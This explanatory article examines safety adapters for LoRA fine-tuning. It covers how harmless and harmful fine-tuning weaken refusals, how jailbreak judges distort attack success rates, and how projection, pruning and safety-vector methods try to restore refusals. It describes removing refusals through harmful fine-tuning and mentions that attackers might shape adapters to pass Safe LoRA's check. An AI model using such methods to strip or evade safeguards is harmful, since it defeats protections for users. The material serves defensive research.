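# Distributable safety adapters and whether safeguards spread as easily as capabilities

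## Adapters, lost refusals and the idea of a shareable safeguard

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes an AI model's behaviour when someone loads it on top of the model. People share adapters for drawing styles, medical questions, coding and many other uses. A safety adapter is an attempt to share a safeguard in the same way, for instance by restoring a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Researchers began proposing safety adapters because ordinary customisation often weakens the refusals a developer trained into a model, and people then share the customised versions without the developer's involvement.

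### Open weights and the stages of training

A language model uses billions of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. A model has open weights when its developer publishes those numbers, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it and share the result. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through a programming interface. Some of these developers also let customers train the model further through that interface, which, as Stanford HAI (2024) pointed out, brings the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

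In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The pre-trained model can continue a document, but it does not reliably answer a question or decline one. To produce an instruction-tuned model, developers then train the pre-trained model on examples of requests and good answers, and usually on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Refusal training is the part of this later stage that teaches the model to turn down harmful requests.

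Fine-tuning is further training of a published model on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose, such as answering legal questions. Many people upload the resulting models, called derivatives, to hosts such as Hugging Face and Civitai. The new training can weaken or remove the original model's refusals.

### How a LoRA adapter works

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each derivative takes up as much space as the original. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the original weights and training only a compact correction to them. For one weight matrix W, the adapted matrix is

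W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16, and the constant α sets the strength of the correction. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is initially zero and training starts from the unmodified model.

A rank-r adapter for a d × k matrix holds r(d + k) weights, a formula that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) also gives. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, a rank-8 adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or one for every 256 in the original. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by adapting only some of the matrices. A hundred customised versions and the base model they share then need about 354 gigabytes of storage,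 instead of 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Files this small are easy to share, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes the growing supply of ready-made adapters on Civitai and Hugging Face.

A user can merge a safety adapter into a model by adding BA to W and saving the result, but anyone who still has the adapter file can subtract BA and remove the safeguard. The safeguard also may not transfer to another model, because BA is a correction to one particular W. The file will load onto another model whose matrices have the same shape, but the formula doesn't guarantee the same effect there.

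### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) drew wide attention to the problem with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained two models for one pass over Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers with no harmful purpose, and had GPT-4 judge the models' answers to harmful requests. The share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

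Those models are now old, and later results are less clear-cut. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on two harmless datasets of 14,624 examples each. They repeated every run with five random seeds, saved the model after each of five passes over the data, and tested each saved version on 440 unsafe requests. Compliance rose substantially in every case, but changing only the seed could move the score of one Llama version between 0.73 and 0.82, so a single run can mislead. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to releases without "Instruct" in the name, and the Llama release of that name is the pre-trained one. If the experiments used those releases, the models had little refusal training to lose.

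Fraser and colleagues also had the Llama model write its own answers to the same harmless questions, then trained it on those answers. Its compliance with unsafe requests rose only slightly, which suggests that the loss of refusals came from the unfamiliar content or format of the training data rather than from the mechanics of LoRA.

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent measurement in *SafeTune*, starting from models that are clearly instruction-tuned. For each of 16 pairs of model and subject, they trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter for one pass over harmless data, then averaged the refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests. The average fell in 15 of the 16 pairs.

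| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not run | not run |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not run | not run |

*Change in refusal rate after fine-tuning, in percentage points.*

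Each figure comes from a single run, and the company behind the study makes the repair library that the study promotes. Still, drops of 20 to 60 points are much larger than the variation that Fraser and colleagues found between seeds. The code column is the most instructive because training on programming examples barely changed one model's refusals but removed most of another's, a difference that the subject of the data could not have predicted. The effect also occurs in larger models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a substantial rise in harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning in models of up to 32 billion weights.

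However, in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning can also make a model safer. They trained four models for up to five passes and picked the version that did best at its task, as a practitioner would. Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 27.0% of unsafe requests before training on school mathematics and to 8.5% afterwards. Llama-3.2-1B's rate rose from 9.4% to 17.1% after training on a set of yes-or-no questions.

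The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness tended to worsen in the first two passes and recover later, but Seth and colleagues stopped after one pass. The studies also measured different things, and a model that fails to refuse may still write nothing harmful.

Published derivatives show similarly mixed results. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with that model and found them 4.9 points less safe on average. One of the eight was the pre-trained model, which had never been instruction-tuned. Excluding that model, the average loss is about 3.1 points, and one derivative was 6 points safer than the original. Four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B lost no safety on average but refused many more harmless requests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic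 Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that safety improved in one family of published medical models and declined in three others.

Harmful training data weakens refusals much more reliably than harmless data does. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, found the damage from harmless data too inconsistent to build an experiment on, so they mixed 1,000 unsafe examples into a set of 20,000. Training on this mixture raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 2.7% to 60.6%.

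### Attack success rate and its judge

Most papers on safety adapters report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers. With thousands of replies to check, researchers nearly always use a program to decide whether each one counts as an answer. Some programs check replies against a list of refusal phrases. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), for example, counts an attack as successful whenever the reply contains none of the listed keywords, so even nonsense counts as a success. Other researchers use a classifier trained for the purpose or ask a general chat model to grade the replies.

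The choice matters a great deal. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) checks several judges against human verdicts on 596 replies. A dedicated classifier caught 97% of the harmful ones, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged really were harmful. Three chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65%. The effect on ASR follows directly:

reported ASR = true rate × recall ÷ precision

Recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. On these replies, the classifier's estimate of the rate of harmful replies is therefore about 17% too high, while the weakest chat model's estimate is less than a tenth of the true rate.

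Judge errors often make comparisons between models unreliable because they don't affect every model equally. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an attack on two Claude models in which a rule-based judge gave Haiku an ASR of 24% and Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) explains that such a reversal can happen when the judge makes more mistakes on one set of replies than on the other. Safety adapters are prone to this problem because they change the style of a model's replies as well as their content. In an extreme case reported by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, a Qwen model trained on multiple-choice questions began answering everything, including harmful requests, with a single letter, and the judge marked many of those letters as unsafe.

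A model can also get a low ASR by refusing too much, and one that refuses everything scores zero. In an audit of 21 open-weight models, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that the model families that blocked more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones, a fault known as over-refusal. Readers need to know both the judge used and the over-refusal rate to interpret an ASR.

### Four things that people call a safety adapter

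The name covers four quite different objects.

One approach uses a calculation to repair an adapter that someone else has trained. Safe LoRA, the best-known example, takes a finished adapter and shifts some of its weights towards directions associated with safety training. The user ends up with an altered copy of their own adapter and no second file.

An adapter that adds refusals is a separate file that the user loads alongside or on top of a fine-tuned model. Han and Takahashi make their adapter once from an instruction-tuned model and then apply it to that model's derivatives.

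A detection adapter makes the model classify a text as harmful or harmless, and the surrounding software determines what happens next. The adapter doesn't change the model's answers to ordinary users. Its quality depends on how many harmful texts it misses and how many harmless ones it flags, which the attack success rate (ASR) for the model's own answers barely measures.

A concept-erasing adapter stops an image model from drawing a chosen thing, such as nudity or a particular person, when a user asks for it. The model still produces a picture, but without the erased concept, so it need not refuse the request.

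### What a safeguard needs in order to spread

Any of these modules can protect people at scale only if four conditions hold. Someone must make the module, and it must fit the model in question, which for a LoRA file means matching shapes and a real effect on that model's weights. Someone must then install it, and later derivatives must keep it when other people train the model further, merge it with another or move to a newer base.

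A safeguard needs all four, so partial success at each step multiplies into low coverage. Suppose a module exists and works on half the derivatives of a popular model, a tenth of the people who could install it do so, and half of the later versions keep it. It would then protect 2.5% of those later versions. Doubling either the share of derivatives it works on or the number of people who install it would raise that to 5%.

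Adapters that add a capability face the same conditions, but getting people to install them is far easier. A person who loads a drawing style wants that style and sees at once when it stops working, whereas lost refusals are easy to miss. Seth and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, while its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A developer who checked only the medical score would have had no reason to look for a safety adapter.

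Five views compete over how safeguards could meet these conditions:

- Safeguards will spread if repair costs the fine-tuner almost nothing, which a quick calculation on the finished adapter could achieve without new data or training.
- Safeguards will spread if someone makes one safety adapter for each base model and all of that model's derivatives can load it.
- Each adapter disturbs a model's safety in its own way, so a safeguard will work only if someone computes a separate correction for each one.
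- People will install a safety module when it does a job they already need done, such as screening the messages that reach their product.
- Safeguards will reach most users only when the hosts that store and run models apply them, so that nobody downstream has to choose to.

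## Repairing a fine-tuned adapter by projection

A fine-tuner who hasn't noticed that a model stopped refusing is unlikely to look for a second file to fix it. Projection methods don't require a second file. Someone runs a short calculation on the weights of a finished adapter and publishes the altered file instead of the original, so everyone who downloads it gets the safeguard without doing anything. Nobody has to train a safety module or collect harmful requests, because the calculation uses weights that developers have already made public.

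Hsu and colleagues started this line of work with Safe LoRA. Many developers release both the pre-trained and the instruction-tuned version of a model, and Safe LoRA uses the difference between their weights to identify what refusal training changed. The hypothesis is that an adapter damages safety where its weight changes depart from this difference, so pulling them back toward it should restore refusals.

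### Safe LoRA step by step

The calculation handles each adapted weight matrix separately. Papers on projection call each one a layer, so an adapter that changes two matrices in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 blocks has 64 layers.

For each layer, the user subtracts the pre-trained weights from the instruction-tuned ones to get the alignment matrix:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

Hsu and colleagues also tried replacing the pre-trained release, which served as the unaligned model, with a chat model whose refusals they had removed. The repaired adapters scored almost the same, so the public pair of models is enough.

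The alignment matrix then defines a projector, a matrix that keeps the part of an update lying in certain directions and discards the rest:

P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

The adapter's update to the layer is ΔW = BA, and multiplying it by P gives the projected update PΔW. The cosine of the angle between ΔW and PΔW is 1 if the projection leaves the update's direction unchanged, and it is lower when more of the update lies outside the directions in V. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with PΔW; otherwise it leaves the layer unchanged. A user can instead choose how many layers to project, and the ones with the lowest cosines are selected.

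Inverting a large matrix is slow, so Hsu and colleagues offer a faster substitute for P:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

Here ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. Computing C took 0.0086 seconds on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 2.17 seconds for P. The repaired adapter keeps its size and format because C(BA) = (CB)A, so only the matrix B changes.

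As a two-dimensional example, let V be a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, and let the update be the column (1, 1). Then VVᵀ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, and ‖V‖ is √10, or about 3.16. C multiplies the first entry of the update by 2.85 and the second by 0.32, giving (2.85, 0.32). The cosine between the old and new updates is 0.78, so Safe LoRA would replace the update if τ were 0.8 and keep it if τ were 0.7. The replacement lies mostly along the first direction, which instruction tuning changed more.

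### What the two formulas do to real weights

The exact projector has a serious problem. When V is square and invertible, the formula collapses:

V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = VV⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹Vᵀ = I

I is the identity matrix, which leaves every update unchanged. In the example, P maps (1, 1) to itself, so the cosine is 1 and no threshold below 1 triggers a repair. The experiments on Llama-2-7B adapted square matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. The difference between two fully trained matrices will almost always be invertible, so the exact version of Safe LoRA should do nothing on that model.

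The working method has an effect because it uses C. In their overview of the procedure, Hsu and colleagues use C for both the cosine test and the replacement. However, they also tested P on Llama-2-7B-Chat after harmful fine-tuning. The harmfulness score, which runs from 1 to 5, was 1.18 with P and 4.66 without repair. An identity matrix can't produce that drop, but rounding errors might, because inverting VᵀV magnifies small inaccuracies when some directions of V are very weak.

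C stretches or shrinks each direction by a factor that depends on the size of V, whereas a true projector would leave unchanged any update already lying in the chosen directions. These factors add up to ‖V‖, so for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix they average ‖V‖/4,096. If instruction tuning moved a typical weight by 0.001, ‖V‖ would be about 4.1 and the average factor about 0.001. An update along V's strongest directions would keep more of its size, but one spread evenly over all directions would almost vanish.

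This shrinkage doesn't show in the small example because its V has entries of 3 and 1, far larger than real changes in weights. Dividing V by 1,000 leaves the cosine at 0.78 but makes the repaired update about (0.003, 0.0003). So on real models, projecting a layer may nearly delete the adapter's update to it. If so, projecting every layer should produce a model very close to the original.

### The original experiments

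Hsu and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on three datasets: 100 harmful examples alone, the same 100 examples mixed with 1,000 dialogues and their summaries, and the harmless Alpaca set. They scored summaries with ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference. For the other two datasets, they used MT-Bench, a test of general conversation that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) with their keyword list.

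| Model and training data | ASR before training | ASR after LoRA | ASR after Safe LoRA | Task score, LoRA → Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful only | 3.0% | 95.8% | 3.0% | MT-Bench 4.54 → 6.34 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, harmful only | 7.3% | 94.9% | 6.4% | MT-Bench 5.85 → 5.05 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, summaries plus harmful | 3.0% | 45.5% | 8.8% | ROUGE 50.7% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, summaries plus harmful | 6.4% | 20.6% | 10.3% | ROUGE 49.4% → 49.0% |
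| Gemma, summaries plus harmful | 2.1% | 93.3% | 32.4% | ROUGE 50.0% → 46.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 3.0% | 86.7% | 6.7% | MT-Bench 5.06 → 5.62 |

*Results of Safe LoRA in the original paper.*

For adapters trained only on harmful data, the researchers projected every layer. Llama-2's scores returned almost exactly to their values before fine-tuning, with harmfulness at 1.055 (originally 1.058) and MT-Bench at 6.34 (originally 6.31). Llama-3 lost the MT-Bench points it had gained from training and ended near its original 5.18. Removing the adapter would have had much the same effect. That is the right outcome for an adapter with only harmful training, but it doesn't show that projection can restore refusals while keeping a useful skill.

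The summary task tests that separation. Fine-tuning raised Llama-2's ROUGE score from 34% to 50.7%, so the adapter contained a skill worth keeping. With τ set to 0.35, Safe LoRA changed 7 of the 64 layers, or 11%, and kept nearly all of the gain. The ASR after repair was 8.8%, close to the 9.7% from training on the summaries without harmful examples. This is the best evidence for the method, since a small part of the adapter seems to have caused most of the damage. Llama-3 needed changes to about 35% of its layers, which Hsu et al. attribute to its weaker original alignment. Gemma still answered about a third of the harmful requests after repair.

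The Alpaca result is harder to interpret because the ASR depends on a keyword list that counts "Hello!" and "illegal" as signs of refusal. A reply can therefore give harmful instructions, mention that they are illegal and still pass as safe. The list also overcounts successful attacks. Before the repair, the ASR was 86.7% but GPT-4's average harmfulness score was only 2.25 out of 5, so many of the counted successes probably did little harm. Both measures fell sharply after the repair, the harmfulness score to 1.09, so the repair probably improved safety, though by an uncertain amount. On Llama-3, Alpaca training at a suitable learning rate raised the ASR by only about three points, and Hsu and colleagues left that case out.

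### Deleting layers instead of projecting them

If projection nearly deletes some layers of an adapter, a simpler method could delete them outright. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does this with SPLoRA, which measures the distance between each layer's update and its projection, then sets the ten updates farthest from their projections to zero. Those layers keep the underlying model's weights, so the model still works.

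SPLoRA ranks layers with a score called E-DIEM, which subtracts the average distance over all layers from each layer's distance and rescales the result. The average and the scale are the same for every layer, so ranking by plain distance would give the same order. Larger updates tend to have larger distances, so the score favours deleting the largest changes made by fine-tuning. The paper also defines the distance with the exact projector. On square invertible matrices that distance should be zero apart from rounding error, so the formula doesn't explain SPLoRA's published results any better than it explains Safe LoRA's.

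The reported improvements are nevertheless large. For adapters trained on summaries and 100 harmful examples, SPLoRA cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR from 25.3% to 6.9%, and Safe LoRA cut it to 8.6%. For Gemma-7B, SPLoRA cut ASR from 70.5% to 25.6%, and Safe LoRA cut it to 33.6%. SPLoRA's ROUGE score on Llama-2 was 30.9%, almost the same as the unrepaired adapter's 31.0%. These figures come from single configurations, and the paper also reports a harmfulness score of 0.79 on a scale that starts at 1, so at least one of its entries must be wrong.

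Ao and colleagues also tried replacing the selected layers with their projections instead of deleting them. On Llama-2, the attack success rate was 6.7% after replacement and 6.9% after deletion. This negligible difference is what one would expect if replacing a layer is nearly the same as deleting it.

The paper also claims about 12.5% less time per answer. The slower model in that comparison is the original without any adapter, and deleting parts of an adapter can't make a model faster than having no adapter at all. Shorter answers after fine-tuning could explain the difference. In any case, an adapter adds no running time once it is merged into the model.

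SPLoRA still needs both public versions of the model, which don't always exist. Ao and Rumchurn (2025), in *S3LoRA*, give the example of LLaVA-Med, a medical model for images and text. Its developers built it on LLaVA, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, so the difference between two LLaMA releases doesn't include the changes that produced LLaVA. Ao and Rumchurn also list models such as GPT-J-6B that exist only in pre-trained form, but these are weaker examples because they never had refusal training to restore.

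S3LoRA needs only the adapter file. It breaks each update into independent directions and finds the strength of each one, known as a singular value. It then computes what share of the total belongs to the strongest:

sharpness = largest singular value ÷ sum of the singular values

An update's sharpness is its largest singular value divided by the sum of them all. An update with singular values of 5, 1, 1 and 1 has a sharpness of 0.63, while one with four equal values has 0.25. S3LoRA deletes the ten layers with the highest sharpness, on the theory that concentrated changes make a model unstable. Before computing the score, it normalises the rows and columns to limit the influence of outliers, then multiplies all the singular values by a common factor to restore the update's size. This rescaling makes practically no difference to the score, because the common factor cancels out.

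This score doesn't measure safety directly. A sharp update could contain a narrow, harmless skill, and a harmful update could spread its effect evenly. Ao and Rumchurn acknowledge that the method assumes a general link between sharpness and risk. Their tests on planning tasks don't establish that link, because fine-tuning hadn't damaged safety there. On the main planning set, fine-tuning alone lowered Llama-2's ASR from 3.7% to 2.4%, and S3LoRA then lowered it to 1.2%.

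Their Alpaca experiment is a better test, since fine-tuning had left the ASR at 25.3%. S3LoRA reduced it to 4.8%, compared with 5.6% for SPLoRA and 7.5% for Safe LoRA. The paper's Gemma results are less trustworthy. Its five ROUGE scores for Gemma-7B match, to two decimal places, those that Ao and colleagues had published for Llama-3-8B, although two are assigned to different methods than before. A copying error seems the most likely explanation.

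These results don't show how much the choice of layers matters. Ao and colleagues found that Safe LoRA mostly picks layers near the start and end of the network while SPLoRA picks them throughout, yet both restored most of Llama-2's refusals. S3LoRA, which uses no information about safety, did about as well. Perhaps all three methods locate the damage in different ways, or perhaps removing any ten updates weakens an adapter enough for the original refusals to return. Removing ten updates at random would be a simple way to test this.

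### Shrinking the update gradually

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues object that replacing or deleting whole layers can discard parts of the adapter that a user needs. Their method, CSULoRA, alters every layer but shrinks only some parts of each update. It starts from the same alignment matrix V, with two changes.

CSULoRA keeps only V's strongest directions, enough to account for 95% of the total squared size, or energy, which avoids the identity problem. For example, if V is diagonal with entries 5 and 1, the first direction holds 25/26 of the energy, or 96%, so CSULoRA keeps that direction and the projector excludes the other.

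It also looks at both sides of the matrix. A weight matrix turns inputs into outputs, so an update can agree with V in the inputs it responds to, the outputs it changes, both or neither. CSULoRA splits each update into these four blocks. It leaves the block that agrees on both sides alone and multiplies each of the others by a factor γ:

γ = 1 / (1 + λ), where λ = E_block / (E_agreed + 0.05 × E_total)

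E stands for energy. The formula for γ comes from balancing two aims, staying close to the original update X₀ and keeping the doubtful block small. For each block, CSULoRA finds the X that minimises ½‖X − X₀‖² + ½λ‖X‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives X − X₀ + λX = 0, so X = X₀/(1 + λ).

With the V whose entries are 5 and 1, and a 2 × 2 update in which every entry is 1, each block is one entry with an energy of 1. For the three doubtful blocks, λ = 1/(1 + 0.05 × 4) = 0.83, so γ = 0.55. The corrected update has rows (1, 0.55) and (0.55, 0.55). When one doubtful block has all the energy, λ reaches 20 and the block keeps about 5% of its size. But a doubtful block with little energy stays almost intact, so a small harmful change could remain if most of the adapter aligned with V.

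A final step turns the result back into an ordinary adapter file. The correction can double an update's rank, and in this example it raises the rank from 1 to 2. CSULoRA therefore finds the nearest matrix of the original rank, which here has rows of about (0.94, 0.63) and (0.63, 0.42). The agreed entry falls from 1 to 0.94, so although CSULoRA is meant to preserve that block exactly, it does so only until this last step.

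Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested the method on the mixture of 19,000 harmless and 1,000 unsafe examples that had badly damaged Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The harmless examples trained the model to follow detailed constraints on its answers, and the task score measures how well it follows them.

| | Llama-3.2-3B: ASR | Llama-3.2-3B: task score | Gemma-3-4B: ASR | Gemma-3-4B: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
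| Before fine-tuning | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| LoRA without repair | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| SPLoRA | 52.3% | 81.2% | 50.2% | 86.8% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

*Repair methods after fine-tuning on data with 5% unsafe examples.*

CSULoRA was the only one of the three repairs that worked on both models. With it, Llama lost about 40% of the skill it had gained in training, and Gemma lost none. The study used one random seed per model and detected refusals by matching phrases.

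SPLoRA barely helped either model, which counts against the idea that deleting any ten layers restores refusals. This dataset had ten times as many harmful examples as the earlier tests, though they made up a smaller share of it, and the damage may have spread across more layers.

At the same threshold, Safe LoRA almost fully repaired Gemma but restored no refusals on Llama, where it also reduced the task score by two points. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used τ = 0.5, the default in the released code. They also looked at 0.35, the value from the original summary experiment, and found that it changed very few layers. The projection itself needs no data, but finding a better threshold for Llama, if one exists, would require data to test the repaired model on harmful requests and on its actual task.

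CSULoRA avoids the threshold by computing γ from the adapter, but it still relies on a chosen 95% cut-off and a chosen value of 0.05 in the formula. It also shares Safe LoRA's main assumption. Instruction tuning teaches a model much more than refusal, and V mixes all of these changes. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues describe the directions they extract as a proxy that may be noisy or incomplete, and they cite research that casts doubt on whether safety occupies separate directions in the weights.

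### Who would run the calculation

Computing time is not an obstacle. If the published times refer to a single layer, C takes about half a second for all 64 layers of a Llama-2 adapter, and even the exact projector takes little more than two minutes. The user also needs both versions of the model, which are about 14 gigabytes each for a model with 7 billion weights stored at 16 bits. Who has the information and the motive to make the repair matters more than these requirements.

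The adapter's author is best placed to run the projection, because they have test data and can measure how much a given threshold reduces task performance. But an author can also intervene during training, for example by adding safe examples. In the experiments by Hsu and colleagues, mixing just ten safe examples into the harmful-only data held Llama-2's ASR to 1.2%. With the summary data, the same ten examples gave 10.3% on Llama-2 and 8.5% on Llama-3, close to Safe LoRA's 8.8% and 10.3%. They failed on Alpaca, where they were outnumbered by 50,000 other examples and the ASR stayed at 80%. Projection is most useful to an author who discovers the damage after training. Authors who never test for refusals, or who wanted to remove them, have no reason to use it.

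A person who downloads an adapter usually can't see its training data, so they have to guess from the weights how many layers to project. Hsu and colleagues increased the number from 7 to 18 and 34 when they raised the harmful share of the training data from 10% to 30% and 50%. They did find some trace of the data in the weights, using an overall score for how closely an adapter matches its projection. For Llama-2, the score was 0.45 after harmful-only training, 0.73 after the mixed summaries and 0.80 after Alpaca. But the Alpaca adapter, which looked safest by this measure, had an ASR of 86.7%, almost twice that of the summary adapter. The score may help identify an adapter that someone trained to be harmful, but it is little use for detecting refusals lost through ordinary fine-tuning.

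A host could compute C once for each popular base model and apply it to every adapter that declares that base, spreading the work over thousands of adapters. Storing C for the 64 layers of Llama-2-7B would take about 2 gigabytes. The host would still have to choose thresholds without test data for most of the tasks, and a bad choice would damage other people's files. Hsu and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how the method works may find ways around it, for example by training an adapter until its cosines pass the test. A host could avoid altering anyone's work by publishing a repaired copy beside each original, but downloaders would then have to choose the repaired copy, a decision that projection was supposed to spare them.

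## One safety adapter reused across many models

Projection requires someone to run a new calculation for every adapter and often to choose a threshold. A reusable safety adapter would need to be trained only once per base model, because anyone with a derivative of that model could add the same file to it. Training takes more work than projection and needs safety data, but that work would fall to someone who knows how to do it. Making such an adapter is hard because it has to restore refusals in derivatives its maker has never seen, without undoing what the derivatives' authors trained them to do.

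### Safety as a difference between two models

The idea grew out of task arithmetic, which treats a skill as a vector of weight changes, calculated by subtracting a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights. Adding that vector to a related model's weights tends to strengthen the skill, and subtracting it tends to weaken the skill.

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, applied this to refusals with a method called RESTA. They deliberately broke Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. The safety vector δ is what that training took away, and the repair adds half of it to a derivative:

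δ = θ_aligned − θ_broken

θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + 0.5δ

Here θ is the set of all a model's weights. If one weight is 0.50 in the aligned model and 0.46 in the broken one, its entry in δ is 0.04, and the repair adds half of that, 0.02, to the same weight in any derivative model. Subtracting the pre-trained model's weights instead of the broken model's would have included the other effects of instruction tuning in δ, as Safe LoRA's alignment matrix does.

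Bhardwaj and colleagues made one vector for LoRA derivatives and another for fully fine-tuned ones. They reused each vector whether the derivative was trained on English, Chinese or Hindi instructions, code, or maths. The average share of harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% for the LoRA derivatives and from 9.2% to 1.5% for the fully fine-tuned ones. These averages cover three question sets, none of which supplied the 100 training examples.

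Several later methods try to isolate the useful part of such a vector. *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models* (2024) uses a mask to pick out the weights that matter for safety, and *LSSF* (2026) keeps only a low-rank part of the vector. *Safety Arithmetic* (2024) removes a harmful direction from the weights and then adjusts the model's activations as it runs.

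*EnchTable* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave safety vectors a harder test by using derivatives that other people had made. It compared RESTA with its own method, also called EnchTable, on three relatives of Llama-3-8B downloaded from Hugging Face.

| Derivative | Unsafe answers: no repair | RESTA | EnchTable | Task score: no repair | RESTA | EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80.2% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 67.4% | 61.6% | 63.2% |
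| Maths | 47.1% | 4.2% | 0.9% | 59.7% | 44.3% | 57.8% |
| Medical | 8.3% | 23.3% | 0.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% | 70.1% |

*Safety vectors on published derivatives. EnchTable's figures are for the version that changes only the attention layers.*

RESTA nearly eliminated unsafe answers from the code model but almost tripled them in the medical model, which had already been fairly safe. It also lowered each model's score on its own task by between 6 and 15 points.

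EnchTable starts in much the same way, with one safety vector per architecture that comes from fine-tuning an aligned model on harmful data. During that fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues use a linear approximation of the model, in which outputs change in proportion to the weights. Earlier research suggests that vectors made this way interfere less with other skills. They then scale the vector to suit each derivative:

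scale = 0.1 × ‖Δ_task‖ / ‖Δ_safety‖

Δ_task is the derivative's difference from the pre-trained model, so the scaled safety vector is a tenth the size of the total change from training. A second factor shrinks the vector further in layers where it overlaps with the task's changes.

The vector had to be scaled to work. When Wu and colleagues added it to the code model unscaled, 80.6% of the model's answers were unsafe, compared with 80.2% without any repair. The coding score didn't change either, so the unscaled vector was probably too weak to have an effect. Even with scaling, the code model became safer than Llama-3-8B-Instruct only in a narrow range, when the factor they had set to 0.1 was between about 0.10 and 0.14.

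EnchTable's vector is therefore reusable, but someone who only downloaded it and added it to that code model would gain nothing. They would also need the pre-trained weights and a program to compute the scale.

### Merging only the layers that need it

In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) kept the reusable part as an ordinary LoRA adapter, trained on harmful requests paired with safe answers from a public dataset. They tried 100 to 2,500 examples, and the safest versions needed no more than 1,000. They made one adapter for each instruction-tuned model and used it to repair adapters for different tasks.

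SafeMERGE borrows Safe LoRA's cosine test to find the layers of a task adapter that depart from the model's safety training. Where a layer fails, it blends in the safety adapter instead of projecting:

ΔW_merged = wΔW_task + (1 − w)ΔW_safe

With w = 0.8, the merged update is four-fifths task and one-fifth safety. Layers that pass the test keep their task update unchanged.

| Model, fine-tuned on school maths | Harmful answers: original model | After fine-tuning | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE | Maths score, fine-tuned → SafeMERGE |
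|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.0% | 27.8% | 10.2% | 7.5% | 27.4% → 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.3% | 28.3% | 15.1% | 8.8% | 78.2% → 78.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 25.3% | 22.3% | 8.2% | 70.1% → 72.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.2% | 22.1% | 19.4% | 10.1% | 77.0% → 78.4% |

*Results on the DirectHarm set of harmful requests, with Llama-Guard-3-8B as judge.*

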